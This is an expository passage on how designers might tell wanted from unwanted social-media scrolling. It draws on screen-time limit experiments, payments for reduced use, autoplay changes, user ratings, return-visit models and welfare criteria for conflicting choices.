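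Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that when there is independent evidence of a particular bias, it is better to model it than to ignore it, even with a rough estimate of its strength. The observer can guard against the worst cases by repeating the inference with several plausible discount factors and checking whether the ranking of policies changes. If it does, reporting the whole set of rewards is more honest than reporting one, though a designer may then be unable to decide.

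## Evidence that could tell wanted from unwanted scrolling

When several reward functions fit the same log, a designer can look for evidence outside the session, such as the plans people make in the morning about their phones, their survey answers, whether they return the next day, and how they react when an app changes. Each kind of evidence can rule out some explanations of the scroller's 90 continuations, but only with a further assumption.

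### Offering people a limit

A hyperbolic discounter would accept a morning offer to lock the app that evening, but an enthusiast would not. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) describe a field experiment in which they made a similar offer. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The 1,933 people in the final analysis initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the apps the researchers tracked, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

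A randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, although most of them could extend it for the current day, usually after a wait. In a separate random draw, a quarter of participants learned that they would receive $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during a later three-week period.

Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89 per cent of those who had the feature set at least one that would have cut their earlier use. In the experiment's last three weeks, which began three weeks after the final survey, 78 per cent still had such limits. Access to the feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

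Someone whose scrolling already follows a consistent plan, like Becker and Murphy's rational addict, has no use for such a limit, since at best it changes nothing and it may stop them when they have good reason to continue. Random slips don't explain the demand for limits either, because they should leave some people using their phones less than they want. Only 0.5 per cent of participants said they used their phones too little, while 42 per cent were content and the rest said they used them too much.

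The offer of a limit doesn't show how people's planning fails, because a hyperbolic discounter and someone whose impulses take over before they think would both want one. Refusing a limit doesn't show that a person is happy with their use, since a naive discounter sees no need for one. Participants with neither limits nor payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though they had just seen their recent average. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people foresee only about three quarters of their temptation.

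A limit on one person's phone also can't change what everyone else does. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), describes research by Bursztyn and colleagues on people who would prefer a platform not to exist but stay because they fear missing out. Using the app is their best option while others are on it, so they might turn down a limit and still wish that everybody scrolled less. An experiment that offers limits to individuals would not detect this constraint.

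### From 22 minutes to 31 per cent

The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, while they lasted. Over the next three weeks, people who had been eligible for them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than those who had not, and over the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps now therefore makes people use them more later, as Becker and Murphy assume in their model.

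Because the researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance, they could also test whether participants would cut back early. Fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payments began, to make the later reduction easier. In the second half of the waiting period, participants cut it by only 2 minutes a day. Yet they correctly predicted how much the payments would reduce their use and that the effect would last. They seem to have known about the habit but not acted on that knowledge. Smokers, by contrast, cut down before a tax rise took effect.

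To measure temptation, Allcott and colleagues treat it as an extra reward per hour that influences people at the moment of choice but not when they choose in advance. The payments make it possible to express this reward in dollars. If $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes a day, cutting a full hour would take 2.50 × 60/56 ≈ $2.68. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks, so the temptation they removed was worth

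2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 per hour

Habit then amplifies the effect of temptation. In the fitted model, an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period directly adds 0.34 minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after and about 0.49 over all later periods. Those added minutes also strengthen the habit, so the long-run effect is 1/(1 − 0.49), or almost twice the immediate one. This raises the effect of temptation from 24 minutes to 48, out of the original 153, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of these participants' social media use.

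The 31 per cent estimate is less certain than the 22-minute reduction. Under the model's assumptions about habit, the limits should have had a growing effect as the habit weakened, but the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, or that people's motivation declined. The estimate is cautious in another respect, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although many people could extend them. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone, so total screen time fell by much less than 22 minutes.

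Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effect of self-control problems varies widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day to app use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. People who overuse the apps may still be better off with them than without them. The researchers value the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, but they cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users net benefits of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

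Later work is consistent with social media doing modest harm. The payments improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. In a 2025 study, deactivating Facebook or Instagram for five additional weeks improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations. These experiments lasted only weeks. The data on limits come from adults in 2020, before short videos became so popular, and the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably increased the limits' effect.

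### Adding a wait or removing autoplay

Allcott and colleagues also let some people extend a limit as soon as they reached it, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes and others couldn't extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, even a short wait should bring people's choices closer to what they prefer on reflection. The team is analysing the results with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer.

The same comparison could help to distinguish hyperbolic discounting from impulse. For the earlier hyperbolic discounter, who gets 3.2 from a video and tiredness worth −9 eight hours later, a 2-minute wait lowers the video's net value from 2.20 to 2.10, and a 20-minute wait lowers it to 1.44. With β = 1, they would still choose to watch 89 and 81 per cent of the time, respectively. They would not prefer to stop until the wait reached nearly three and a half hours. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system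 model, someone who has had enough leaves as soon as the impulse passes. A sharp drop after 2 minutes would therefore suggest impulse, and a gradual decline would suggest discounting. An enthusiast would usually wait, unless they found something better to do.

Kleinberg and colleagues similarly propose learning from changes to autoplay. Turning autoplay off leaves every video available and adds only a tap. If the effort of a tap reduces the scroller's preference gap from 2.20 to 2.10, they continue 89 per cent of the time instead of 90. If they continued only 60 per cent of the time, the random-error model could explain it only by assuming that a tap reduces the gap by about 1.8, which is most of it.

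A platform could also compare types of content. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip probably appeals more to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that all such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about how a change affects people, which data alone can't supply. They don't test the proposals on real users.

People may scroll much less in response to a small deterrent even if they wanted to scroll. Someone who only slightly prefers the next video may sensibly not bother to tap for it. Allcott and colleagues' participants gave up 39 per cent of their use for $2.50 an hour, so they placed little value on much of it even at the moment of choice. A researcher could test for such a weak preference by offering the same person a small payment to stop. Removing autoplay may also make the feed less pleasant, in which case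 the experiment changes the reward as well as the constraint.

Allcott and colleagues define an addictive feature as one that people use in the moment but would choose in advance not to have. A merely engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more use in future. Both kinds lengthen sessions, but a platform could tell them apart by turning a feature on for a random half of the people who have set limits on their use. If people in that half then tighten their limits, the feature is probably addictive, and if they relax them, it is probably only engaging. The difference also matters in lawsuits over social media addiction. In March 2026, in the first of thousands of these cases to reach trial, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages.

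### Asking people what they wanted

Researchers can also ask people whether a session was worth it. Session lengths alone aren't enough to distinguish the two-system model's *q* (the chance that considered interest survives each video) from its *p* (the chance that a video appeals to impulse). Kleinberg and colleagues prove that ratings after each session can help distinguish them. The table gives the average utility of short and long sessions for two people, if each wanted video adds 3 and every video subtracts 1 for lost time.

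| Session length | *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 videos | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 videos | 38.7 | −5.7 |

The first person's long sessions are much better than their short ones, while the second person's long sessions leave them worse off than if they had never opened the app.

In a simpler survey, people would say how many videos they had wanted to watch. The scroller's sessions average ten videos, so *p* is 0 if they wanted all ten and 5/6 if they wanted five. Kleinberg and colleagues advise platforms to use such answers to learn about their content, but they advise against minimizing regret, since people who never open the app have no regretted use.

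Surveys of real users have mostly asked about individual posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Because people choose whom to follow, comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices.

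Twitter's algorithm selected angrier tweets than the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and tweets more hostile to users' political opponents (by 0.24). Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. Milli and colleagues then built a hypothetical timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but may have contained more content that agreed with users' existing views.

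These results are evidence against the idea that engagement measures what people value, at least for political tweets. But ratings of individual tweets don't show how many tweets a person wants to see. Someone may like each of forty videos and still regret watching so many because they lost sleep.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* compared what people engaged with to what the same people said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed. They engaged no more with reliable sources than with unreliable ones, but gave the reliable ones significantly more coins.

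The final sample had only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded four others for showing no gap. The study can therefore describe the gap but not estimate how common it is. The tasks also differed in that participants could react to every post but had to divide a limited number of coins among them. Someone mildly curious about a conspiracy theory could therefore click on it and give it no coins without contradicting themselves.

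### Whether people come back

Agarwal and colleagues propose inferring considered preferences from return visits instead of session length. They assume that a worthwhile session makes people more likely to return for a long time, while one that only appealed to impulse has a brief effect. They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. At any moment, the rate of visits is

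base rate + Σ [*Af* exp(−*f*Δ) + *Bg* exp(−*g*Δ)]

The sum covers all past sessions, and Δ is the time since each one. A session directly triggers an average of *A* further visits through impulse and *B* through utility, and both numbers depend on what the person watched. The impulse effect fades at rate *f*, and the utility effect fades at the slower rate *g*.

In the paper's simulations, *f* is 4 and *g* is 1. A session with *A* = 0.4 and *B* = 0.1 triggers half a visit on average, and so does one with *A* = 0.1 and *B* = 0.4. But if time is in days, the average number of visits triggered more than a day later is 0.04 for the first session and 0.15 for the second. Someone who has watched the timing of many visits could therefore tell which content had the lasting effect.

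Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits will recover both effects. One condition is that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the person visited before, and a feed that adapts to its users may violate this. The researchers tested the method only on data simulated from their own model.

Even when the method works, it separates a fast effect from a slow one, and the researchers assume that the slow effect is utility. Habits can also fade slowly. The payments in Allcott and colleagues' study still affected behaviour in the second three-week period after they ended, so treating every lasting effect as utility could mean mistaking habit for satisfaction. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. The method could also miss satisfaction, since a video that teaches someone to fix a dripping tap may leave them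 with no reason to return.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also counting how many people visit. When a change lengthens sessions, the content has probably become more addictive if fewer people visit, and people are probably benefiting if more do. This assumes that people think before opening the app. But more than 70 per cent of Allcott and colleagues' participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke, which sounds more like a reflex.

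### Which choice counts

All these methods rely on more behaviour, since setting a limit at noon, rating a tweet and returning the next day are also choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to a policy that includes them. An observer could treat the limit as the person's considered preference and the scrolling as a lapse, or could suppose that at noon the person underestimates how much they will need to unwind. The $1.09 an hour measures the difference between choices made in advance and choices made in the moment, and calling it temptation assumes that the choice made in the moment is the mistake.

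The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a welfare criterion that doesn't require deciding which of a person's conflicting choices reflects what they want. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, in any situation the observer considers relevant. In Allcott and colleagues' model, the average participant uses the apps for 153 minutes a day but would choose about 105 without temptation. If satisfaction falls steadily on either side of each preferred amount, the criterion ranks 153 minutes above 200, and 105 above 60, because the person would make those choices with or without temptation. It can't rank 105 against 153, so it leaves open whether the extra 48 minutes are good for the person.

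Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to disregard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood their options. This could apply to someone who lost track of time, but not to someone who knows it is one in the morning and watches another video anyway.

A philosophical account of authenticity gives a reason to favour one of the choices. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people have, and second-order desires, which they endorse on reflection. For Brown, being authentic partly means acting on desires one endorses. Brown argues that recommendation systems frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires.

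On this view, a screen-time limit counts for more than the scrolling only if the person endorses it, not just because they chose it earlier. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to be a painter. Someone might likewise set a limit to please a partner. To find out whether they endorse it, an observer would have to ask why they set it.

Brown also accepts that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. Allcott and colleagues asked people in surveys for their ideal screen time, then encouraged them to set limits to match. The questions may have helped create the preference that the limits served, and different questions might have led to different limits. That wouldn't make the preference false, and most people kept their limits for weeks after the last survey.

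A platform that takes both requests and clicks seriously still has to decide how much weight to give each. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people describe what they want in ordinary language, such as content that helps them learn about other perspectives. A language model's judgements train a smaller model to predict how well each item fits the request. In its basic form, the system then ranks items by

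engagement score + weight × predicted fit with the request

In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, the system increased people's sense of control and satisfaction without reducing engagement. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the platform could choose the weight through randomised tests, as platforms usually do, or let users set it themselves. A test judged by viewing time would favour whichever weight keeps people watching longest. If users set the weight themselves, the setting they want may change during the day.
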